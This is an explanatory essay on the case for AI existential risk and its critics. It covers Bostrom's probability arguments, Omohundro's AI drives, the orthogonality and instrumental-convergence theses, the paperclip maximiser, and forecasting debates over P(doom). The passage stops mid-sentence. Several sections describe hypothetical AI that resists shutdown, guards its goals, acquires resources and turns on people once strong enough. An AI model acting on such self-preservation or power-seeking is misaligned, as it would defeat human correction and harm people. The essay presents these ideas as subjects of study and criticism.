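# Criticisms of Bostrom's and Less Wrong's Case for Existential Risk: Probability, Risk Aggregation and the Drives of Intelligence

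## The argument that the critics attack

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, treated such risks as a separate category in *Existential Risks* (2002). His list included nuclear war, engineered disease, self-replicating nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Over the next decade, Bostrom and writers around Less Wrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, developed the idea into an argument about what humanity should address first.

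The argument combines a claim about value with a claim about machines. The first is that the future could hold so many lives that even a slight reduction in the risk of losing it outweighs almost any other good deed. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and remove obstacles, including people. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other, but together they put AI near the top of the world's priorities.

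### What counts as existential

In Bostrom's first definition, an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Both parts of the definition are wider than they look. "Earth-originating intelligent life" need not mean *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom (2012) explains in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that if people evolved or engineered themselves into something else, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

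Extinction is also only one of four classes of existential risk in the later paper, published in a journal in 2013. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity and waste it, for instance by giving way to machines without conscious experience. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. A stable world government that permanently blocked new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

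### Credence, Bayes' rule and expected value

Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires. Human extinction has never happened, so its risk can't be estimated this way, and nobody would survive it to learn by trial and error. Bostrom therefore uses "probability" to mean credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Specifically, he means the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence available at the time.

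A risk in this sense can exist even where there is no physical danger. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding whether to go ahead did not yet know this. He thought it misguided to put the probability of an eventual existential disaster below 25%. Ten years later, he described estimates of 10–20% for the current century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and added that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

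Less Wrong made this way of handling uncertainty a discipline for everyday thought. On its view, people should assign each belief a probability, update it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and use the resulting probabilities to decide what to do. Yudkowsky explained Bayes' rule in an essay that won readers well outside the forum. The science writer John Horgan says in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the essay helped him understand the rule, or at least gave him the illusion that he did.

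A cave that Bostrom uses as an illustration will serve to show the rule at work. The cave is unsafe, he says, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Suppose that a traveller starts with a credence of 0.1 that there is a lion. She then finds fresh tracks at the entrance. Suppose also that such tracks appear at 90% of caves with a lion and at 10% of caves without one. Bayes' rule gives her new credence:

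(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

Counting caves gives the same answer. Of 100 caves, 10 have a lion, and 9 of those 10 have tracks. Nine of the 90 caves without a lion also have tracks, so half of the caves with tracks contain a lion.

To decide whether to go in, she needs the expected value of entering, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let a dry night be worth 1, a meeting with the lion −100, and a night outside 0. If her credence in the lion is 0.5, the expected value of entering is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5, so she should stay out. She should stay out even if her credence is only 0.01, since the expected value is still slightly negative, at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Even a credence this low can decide the matter when the loss is large enough, and Bostrom's case for attending to existential risk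 has the same form, with a far larger loss.

### How a tiny cut in risk comes to equal a hundred million lives

To show how great a loss human extinction would be, Bostrom starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would prevent all the history that could still take place.

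Bostrom then puts a number on that history. He assumes that lives usually have positive value and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He assumes too that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person exists yet. These are simplifications, and he says that one could relax them. The rest is multiplication. A billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years. Bostrom speaks only of lives "of normal duration", but a round century yields his total:

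10^9 people × 10^9 years = 10^18 years of human life

10^18 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now let some project reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^−2 and a millionth is 10^−6, so the reduction is 10^−8, or one in a hundred million:

10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

The project has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom treats this figure as a minimum because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he reaches 10^52 lives.

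The last multiplication credits the project with a share of the entire billion years. That is right only if a humanity that escapes the catastrophe then goes on to enjoy most of them, and Bostrom sees that the value of escaping depends on what could still go wrong later. He expects later risk to be low, perhaps extremely low, once humanity has reached technological maturity in good order. By then it would have colonies that no disaster on a single planet could destroy, fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice about the dangers that remained. (Those reasons already reach beyond the Earth-bound future behind the figure of 10^16.)

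Bostrom draws from the calculation a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He recommends it to people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and he calls it a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral ends. Maxipok does not mean planning for the worst case. Some existential risk will always remain, so a rule based only on the worst case would imply that everyone should start partying at once. In a footnote, Bostrom sets aside the unsolved problems that infinite values and extremely small chances raise for this kind of ethics.

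### Omohundro's drives

None of this is specific to AI. In 2002 Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways in which humanity might die out, behind the malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation that we may be living in. In his example, programmers mistakenly give a machine the wrong goal, and when it is asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. In the same paper, he recommended developing superintelligence early to help against the other dangers.

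In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave a general reason to fear machines with harmless-looking goals. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will develop certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. According to Omohundro, a goal-seeking system will model its own workings and improve itself. It will clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, a formula that scores the desirability of every outcome, and it will come close to rational economic behaviour. It will protect its utility function from change, its measurements of utility from corruption, and itself from harm. It will also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

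Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot, which he presented at a conference in March 2008 (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). If the robot chooses actions by how much chess they lead to, allowing itself to be switched off scores very low because it could then play no more chess. The robot will therefore act to prevent a shutdown, even if no programmer gave it a fear of death. Computing power, energy and matter would all help it to play more or better chess, and its goal gives no weight to the people who now own them. Omohundro expected the robot to break into other machines, copy itself and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the point about shutdown to one conditional sentence. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had easily explained it to friends, and that men in his audiences had stood up,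 red in the face, to dispute it.

Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why a machine would have a utility function. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards, and a clever opponent could sell them each leg of the trip. Omohundro reads the expected utility theorem as generalising this example: an agent that wants to avoid all such losses must behave as if it maximised expected utility, with credences that it updates by Bayes' rule. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. In the limit it would become an expected-utility maximiser, an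 agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own ranking of outcomes. Omohundro thus predicts that such machines will approach the standard that Less Wrong recommends to people.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and tell its enemies, to deter them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Basic AI drives* also mentions systems whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible.

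### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a more careful version of the argument. He separates final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it has because they help to achieve something else. He also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people feel no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

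Bostrom's first claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost every degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so someone with monstrous or pointless aims can be highly intelligent, whether or not philosophers would call that person fully rational. The thesis concerns which kinds of AI are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page from Yudkowsky's circle, stresses that the possible designs include kind AIs as well as makers of paperclips. A Less Wrong post, *General purpose intelligence*, narrows the claim further, to say only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. It leaves out lower levels of intelligence because one can always make an agent stupider.

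The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals are convergent: reaching them improves an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom concludes that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". When he introduces the thesis, he writes "almost any" instead of "many", and the difference matters to several critics. He names five such goals, most of which closely resemble one of Omohundro's drives.

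| Bostrom's convergent goal | Why it helps with most final goals | Nearest drive in Omohundro |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Self-protection |
| Goal-content integrity | A later self with different goals would stop working for the present one | Protection of the utility function |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Self-modelling and self-improvement |
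| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same inputs | Efficient use of resources |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy are useful for nearly any project | Acquisition of resources |

Each goal comes with qualifications. Software that can copy itself may care more about preserving its goals than about preserving its hardware. An agent with equally strong rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding. Bostrom doubts that every agent has reason to remove all its inconsistencies, as in Omohundro's limiting case, because an agent that expects no bookmakers to exploit them, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping some.

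He hedges less about a superintelligence without rivals. If its only final goal were to calculate the decimals of pi, it would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. It might cooperate with people while that produced more decimals, but its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying them. Its earlier good behaviour would therefore offer no assurance.

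### Yudkowsky's version and the paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky added claims about speed and human values. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the whole position in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are two of the five theses. Another is the intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine clever enough to improve itself will find further improvements and soon far exceed human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this idea to I. J. Good in 1965. The last two theses hold that human values are complex, so nobody will hit on them by accident, and fragile, so getting most of them right may still lose nearly everything. MIRI compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's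 phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to him.

The paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible, combines these theses in one example. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* says paperclips were chosen because they carry no emotional charge and nobody is likely to build such a machine. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizers* (2009), a maximiser of roughly human ability might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start to manufacture them. It would also make itself more intelligent, but only because intelligence yields paperclips. Eventually it would start using the matter around it, including humans, not out of hostility but because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". In a summary that Bryan Caplan printed on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky writes that leaving a person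 alive has an opportunity cost for the maximiser, measured in paperclips.

Bostrom argues that modest goals offer limited protection, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If the machine maximises expected utility, it can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it will keep testing them and gathering resources for more tests unless another action has higher expected utility.

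Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* traces the paperclip example to Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. It reports that Yudkowsky says he meant a story in which people gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from outside, so better instructions would not have helped. He has since disowned the reading, still common, that the example warns about careless instructions, as if a factory owner had asked for paperclips and got too many.

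### What the argument assumes

To get from these materials to the conclusion that AI risk deserves priority over almost everything else, the argument needs nine assumptions.

1. A reasonable person can attach a credence to a catastrophe that has never happened, and that credence is good enough to act on.
2. Separate estimates, whether for the steps of a scenario or from different people, combine into one meaningful probability of doom.
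3. Humanity gets to enjoy most of its long future once it has survived the present danger, because risk then falls and stays low.
4. Value multiplied by probability remains a sound guide when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, and future lives add up as the calculation requires.
5. High intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
6. A final goal survives the growth of intelligence, so that a paperclip maximiser that becomes vastly more intelligent still wants paperclips.
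7. Convergent instrumental reasons are strong enough, in the situations that a real AI would face, to lead to dangerous conduct.
8. Advanced AI will come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser, and the mathematics of such agents supports the step from having a goal to seeking power.
9. The systems that companies actually train have these tendencies, or will have them as they become more capable.

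## Whether an unprecedented catastrophe can be given a probability

The first assumption on the list is that a reasonable person can attach a credence to a catastrophe that has never happened, and that this credence is good enough to act on. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper deny the first half, arguing that no method could give the odds of the human future because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), mainly attack the second half. They argue that the estimates for AI are too poorly supported for governments to use, though they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

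### Popper's argument from future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that social science can discover laws of history and read the future from them, as Marxists claimed to do. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, turns the argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. The core of it has three steps:

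1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Masrani illustrates with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it.

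Popper ruled out unconditional forecasts of anything that new knowledge could change, though he allowed that an economist could predict what will happen under stated conditions. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani extends the exclusion to probabilities, such as a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. He argues that to assign such a figure, a forecaster would have to spread probability over a set of events that nobody yet knows. Elsewhere he gives the example of a person living in 1200, who could not have had even a low credence that the internet would appear in the 1990s, because the idea was not available to them.

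This last step is weaker than the ones before it. MacIntyre's example shows that nobody can describe an invention before it exists, but a forecast doesn't always require such a description. A cancer specialist can think it likely that treatment will improve over the next thirty years without knowing what the new treatments will be. And people already have the concept of an AI catastrophe and argue about it in detail, unlike the concept of the internet in 1200.

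The objection is partly right. Discoveries that nobody has thought of could make AI much safer or much more dangerous. A forecaster must account for them without knowing how much weight to give them. That is a good reason to distrust a precise probability, though it doesn't make the probability meaningless.

Masrani has a second argument for the stronger conclusion, adapted from the physicist David Deutsch. In an endless row of balls that alternate between white and black, half seem to be black. If we rearrange the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one, which is possible because neither colour runs out, two thirds seem to be black. Neither order is the correct one, so the probability of drawing a black ball has no definite value. Possible futures are also infinite (in one somebody shouts "1", in another "2", and so on), so the probability of a future containing an extinction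 would have no definite value either.

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter elliotthornley replied that a die roll can also happen in infinitely many ways, since somebody might shout any number while the die is in the air, yet the chance of a 1 is still one in six. A sympathiser of Masrani's objected that only the die's six faces are outcomes of interest. elliotthornley pointed out that extinction likewise has only two outcomes of interest, since humanity either goes extinct before 2100 or does not. This answers the argument from infinity but doesn't supply a probability, because the two outcomes, unlike the faces of a die, are not symmetrical.

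### Climate, comets and Christmas guests

Max Daniel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that Masrani's arguments prove too much. If they were sound, Daniel said, he could not assign a probability distribution to the number of guests at his Christmas party. They would also undermine climate policy, since the damage from warming in 2100 depends on batteries, carbon capture and other technology that nobody has developed yet. He concluded that forecasts about climate and AI differ only in degree.

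Masrani answers that climate forecasts do differ in kind from forecasts about AI, because they rest on laws rather than trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect and on the physical limits to how much water vapour warm air can hold. Trends can stop. *The Population Bomb* extrapolated exponential population growth and predicted famines in the 1970s that did not come. Masrani thinks a forecast that extends the growth of computing power until machines match the brain makes the same mistake.

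The contrast holds for comets but less clearly for climate, because physics can predict how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause but not how much people will emit. A climate forecast for 2100 is therefore conditional on emissions, which can only be guessed from assumptions about politics and technology. Masrani's own appendix casts further doubt on such forecasts by quoting the statistician Nate Silver on a 2008 survey, in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. Climate policy still relies on conditional forecasts, and Popper allows them, so he must also allow a forecast that begins "if companies build systems of such-and-such ability without better means of control". AI lacks a tested theory for predicting what would follow from that condition, whereas physics provides one for emissions.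 This is a serious difference, but it is a difference of degree in the quality of the theory.

### Credences that look like measurements

The other half of the Popperian complaint concerns what people do with credences once they have them. In a working paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine a donor, Shivani, with $10,000 to give. They assume 10^15 future lives, and they suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 of a percentage point. Shivani would pay for one hundred-thousandth of those grants:

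10^15 lives × 10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^5 lives

If she gave the money to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, at about $3,500 for each life saved, she would save about three people.

Masrani objects that the two results are not comparable. The charity evaluator GiveWell worked out the malaria figure from field data, while somebody simply supposed the 0.001. They look like the same sort of quantity because they are written in the same notation. Ben Chugg adds in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* that a conflicting study could force GiveWell to correct its estimate. But if one person believes that work on AI safety will cut the risk by 5%, and another says 10^−19%, no data can settle who is closer. Chugg concedes that GiveWell's estimates also contain some guesswork and that the difference is one of degree, but he thinks scepticism should increase with the amount of guesswork.

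Mauricio, a student who debated these questions with Masrani in a series of posts, replied that people can only act on their credences. Whether you take an umbrella depends on how likely you think rain is, even if you never put a number on it. He agreed that explicit numbers can make guesses look more authoritative than they are, but took this as a reason to give wide intervals. He also worried that Masrani's approach of acting on the best available explanation ignores the second-best one, even when it implies a danger serious enough that a careful person would take precautions.

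Masrani answered that nobody improves physics by averaging quantum mechanics and general relativity. That is true, but Mauricio did not need to average explanations. A doctor who is unsure between two diagnoses considers what each treatment would do if either diagnosis were right, and how seriously to take each diagnosis, without blending them into a third. Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid in any decision under uncertainty, although it need not involve exact numbers.

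In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani treats probability as a tool that people can choose whether to use. We give a die a one-in-six chance of landing on 4 because it is useful to do so, and we might choose another figure if the die fell in sand. Anyone who applies the tool to the far future then has to defend the assumptions behind it with data or a physical theory. That demand is reasonable and doesn't depend on Popper's proof. Narayanan and Kapoor make it central to their case.

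### Where a number could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor write about public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely burden companies and users in order to reduce a speculative risk. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past frequencies, to a theory, or to her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

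To estimate a probability from frequencies, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing a different class might shift the estimate by about 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

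A good theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of an event that has no recorded cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the energy of an impact to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of calculations based on the assumption that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would help to estimate when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

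The remaining method is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it needs evidence or theory just as the other methods do, and only spares the forecaster from showing them. This goes slightly too far, because people often judge well without being able to explain how, and an insurer does not ask an experienced underwriter for a proof. But the underwriter's judgements have been tested against many outcomes. Whether extinction forecasters have been tested in a comparable way depends on what can be learned from their record.

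### The tournament of 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, with Tetlock among the organisers. The participants were "superforecasters", people who had shown skill at predicting political and economic events, and specialists in subjects such as AI. Over several months, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with money as an incentive.

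The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts. The method had worked about as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to guess what others will say than to look for the truth themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption where there is little evidence to study. They expect the second to fail in any repeat of the tournament, because participants could now aim for the published medians.

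| Probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute reported that few participants changed their minds after arguing with each other, and in a follow-up study it traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

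Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the superforecasters and the subject specialists wrote for their estimates, and found no special models or data behind either group's numbers. One forecaster imagined an AI cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Another thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. If they had to choose between the groups, Narayanan and Kapoor would side with the superforecasters, since trained forecasters have outperformed subject specialists in past research.

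The essay also gives reasons to suspect that estimates run high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which may lead cautious forecasters to raise their estimates. An uncertain forecaster who follows the rule will also report the average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, her average is about 3.4%, although the middle figure is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this inflates estimates, but the average is the correct number for a decision based on expected value. They also acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those aside.

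Estimates vary even more outside tournaments. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15% and described herself as an optimist. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, Liron Shapira debated that question with Masrani and Chugg on his show, Doom Debates. Shapira grants that if nearly everyone's figure lay between 10% and 90%, arguing about 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But he says that more than a third of his guests do not accept that range, and that some give figures such as 0.1%. On this view, asking for the number is useful because it shows how much people disagree, even if nobody can say who is right.

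### What the Dutch book argument proves

Some defenders hold that people must assign probabilities. elliotthornley writes that those who refuse are open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.3 that an AI system will shut down a national power grid by 2030, and a credence of 0.8 that none will. These add up to 1.1. To her, a ticket that pays £100 if the shutdown happens is worth 0.3 × £100 = £30, and a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't happen is worth £80. A bookmaker sells her both tickets at these prices.

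| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on a shutdown, price £30 | +£70 | −£30 |
| Ticket on no shutdown, price £80 | −£80 | +£20 |
| Total | −£10 | −£10 |

Anna has paid £110 for a guaranteed £100. If her credences had added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for £90, and she would have had to pay him £100. She avoids both losses only if her credences add up to exactly 1. A bookmaker can use similar bets against anyone whose credences break the other rules of probability.

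A related argument uses accuracy instead of money. A credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the shutdown happens, Anna's two credences total 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13. If it doesn't, they total 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have totalled 1.125 and 0.125. Both totals are lower, so she could have known in advance that 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate whether or not the shutdown happened.

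Both arguments show that credences should fit together, but not what they should be. Someone who assigns 0.01 to an event and 0.99 to its not happening is as safe from the bookmaker as someone who assigns 0.9 and 0.1. The Dutch book also depends on Anna's willingness to buy or sell a bet at a single price, as another commenter pointed out in reply to elliotthornley. If she has no such price, the bookmaker cannot set up the bets. Bets on extinction have a further problem, because nobody could collect the winnings. Even someone certain of extinction would pay nothing for such a bet, so the price would not reveal her credence.

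Masrani also discusses Dutch books, and the idea that the probability calculus contains laws of rationality, in *Re longtermism* (2021). The Dutch book argument has limited force against his claim that people may put probability aside entirely. It is more effective against someone who uses probabilities when they suit her but ignores the rules that connect them.

### Acting without a number

Another reply is that anyone who refuses to give a probability still acts on one. If a safety rule costs £1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that a government values at £1 trillion, the rule pays for itself when the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because its costs outweigh its benefits is treating the probability as lower than 0.1%, even if it says that the probability can't be estimated.

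elliotthornley presses a similar point against critics of longtermism. To escape its conclusions, he argues, they must be almost certain of claims such as that humanity will never spread to the stars. A credence below one in a billion that 10^24 people will ever live implies a willingness to stake £1 billion against that future in order to win £2. Few people would take that bet. So, in his view, it is the denial of longtermism that makes strong claims about the future.

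The reply is limited because a decision shows at most that a probability is above or below some threshold, and only when the decision is based on expected costs and benefits. A government might reject the safety rule because it thinks it has no right to impose such costs based on a disputed belief. Narayanan and Kapoor give this reason themselves, and it doesn't commit them to any probability. But they do make some quantitative claims. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk.

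A reader challenged that last claim in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and he thought that policies should also do good if the risk is high. The criticism is fair. Unreliable estimates don't make the risk small or show that doing nothing is safe. To favour inaction, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the premise, given in a footnote, that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. Many people accept that principle in politics, but someone who thinks the public deserves protection from an unproven danger can reject it without making a mistake about probability.

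Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that they can't work this out from a P(doom) without knowing which prevention efforts it already includes. One can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their products controllable as part of ordinary development.

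Forecasters defend their place in policy on more practical grounds. Readers interpret words such as "negligible" and "very unlikely" very differently, while 2% means the same to everyone. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes as news arrives. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted each other about whether it would. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, stood at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% two weeks before the invasion. This was more useful than conflicting headlines, but it is a single success, and it concerns a war between states, for which there are many historical precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that precise language does not help much if the listener turns the number back into a vague feeling, as they think officials do with P(doom).

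### A range in place of a number

Instead of holding a single credence or none, a person can hold a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Somebody might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century between 0.1% and 10%, without favouring any point in between, because her evidence is too thin to support anything more exact. She isn't claiming that the range contains a true figure.

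She can still make comparisons. elliotthornley argued that probabilities for the distant future must exist, because betting that next year's population will be at least 7 billion is obviously better than betting that it will be at least 8 billion. But as another commenter replied, this follows from logic alone. The first bet wins whenever the second does, so comparing them doesn't require a probability.

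A range of credences can also protect Anna from a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker. Suppose her credence in the power-grid shutdown now ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, so her credence in no shutdown ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. She buys a £100 ticket only at or below the bottom of the relevant range and sells only at or above the top. She will then pay at most £10 + £70 = £80 for the pair of tickets and sell the pair for at least £30 + £90 = £120. Exactly one ticket pays £100, so neither trade can guarantee her a loss. But if a seller offers the tickets separately at £15 and £75, she may refuse both and miss a certain profit of £10.

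A probability range can show which policy decisions depend on the exact probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and its probability is between 0.1% and 10%. A measure certain to prevent it then has an expected benefit of between 1 and 100 units. The measure is worth taking throughout the range if it costs half a unit, and never worth taking if it costs 200. If it costs 20, the answer depends on where in the range the probability lies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit many different estimates, which amounts to choosing measures that are worth taking throughout the range. For most of the disputed proposals, such as a halt to AI development, the answer changes within the range, so people have to decide on other grounds, such as caution or the burden of proof.

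Somebody must also choose the ends of the range, and that choice can be as arbitrary as a single figure. Using the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament would make the range depend partly on who happened to take part. Evidence can also widen a range. The traveller outside the lion's cave finds tracks that are nine times as likely if there is a lion inside as if there is not. If her credence ran from 0.01 to 0.5 beforehand, Bayes' rule raises the lower end to about 0.08 and the upper end to 0.9, so her range is wider even though she has learned something important.

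*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why asteroid risk has a fairly stable number while AI risk may have only a range. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Every new measurement of an orbit is much more likely under some estimates of asteroid risk than under others, so people who start with very different estimates converge. Another year of AI progress without disaster may be equally likely under a theory that predicts doom and one that predicts safety, in which case the ratio is 1 and each side keeps its original odds. Sometimes the same news moves people in opposite directions. If a new model finds thousands of unknown software flaws, one observer may see a weapon and another a way to repair the flaws.

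The essay describes this as a property of the problem that unlimited intelligence would not remove. A critic in the comments argued that a sufficiently patient reasoner could settle the matter, because disputes about AI draw on algorithms, economics and politics, and the world is full of evidence about all of these. The disagreement depends on whether the two theories predict the same things until the end. A ratio of exactly 1 is an assumption, and research can undermine it by finding an observation on which the theories differ.

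### What a track record can show

A commenter called Linch replied to Chugg that forecasters' success on other questions might support their estimates of extinction, even if they cannot justify those estimates. He wrote that nobody should trust a person's claim to be accurate at one in ten billion if that person is inaccurate at one in ten. He added that it is easy to lie with numbers but even easier to lie without them. Chugg preferred to judge the argument itself, regardless of who made it.

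Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little such a record might reveal about rare events. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he would report a one-in-a-million danger as ten thousand times larger than it is. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With ε for the floor of 1%, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly:

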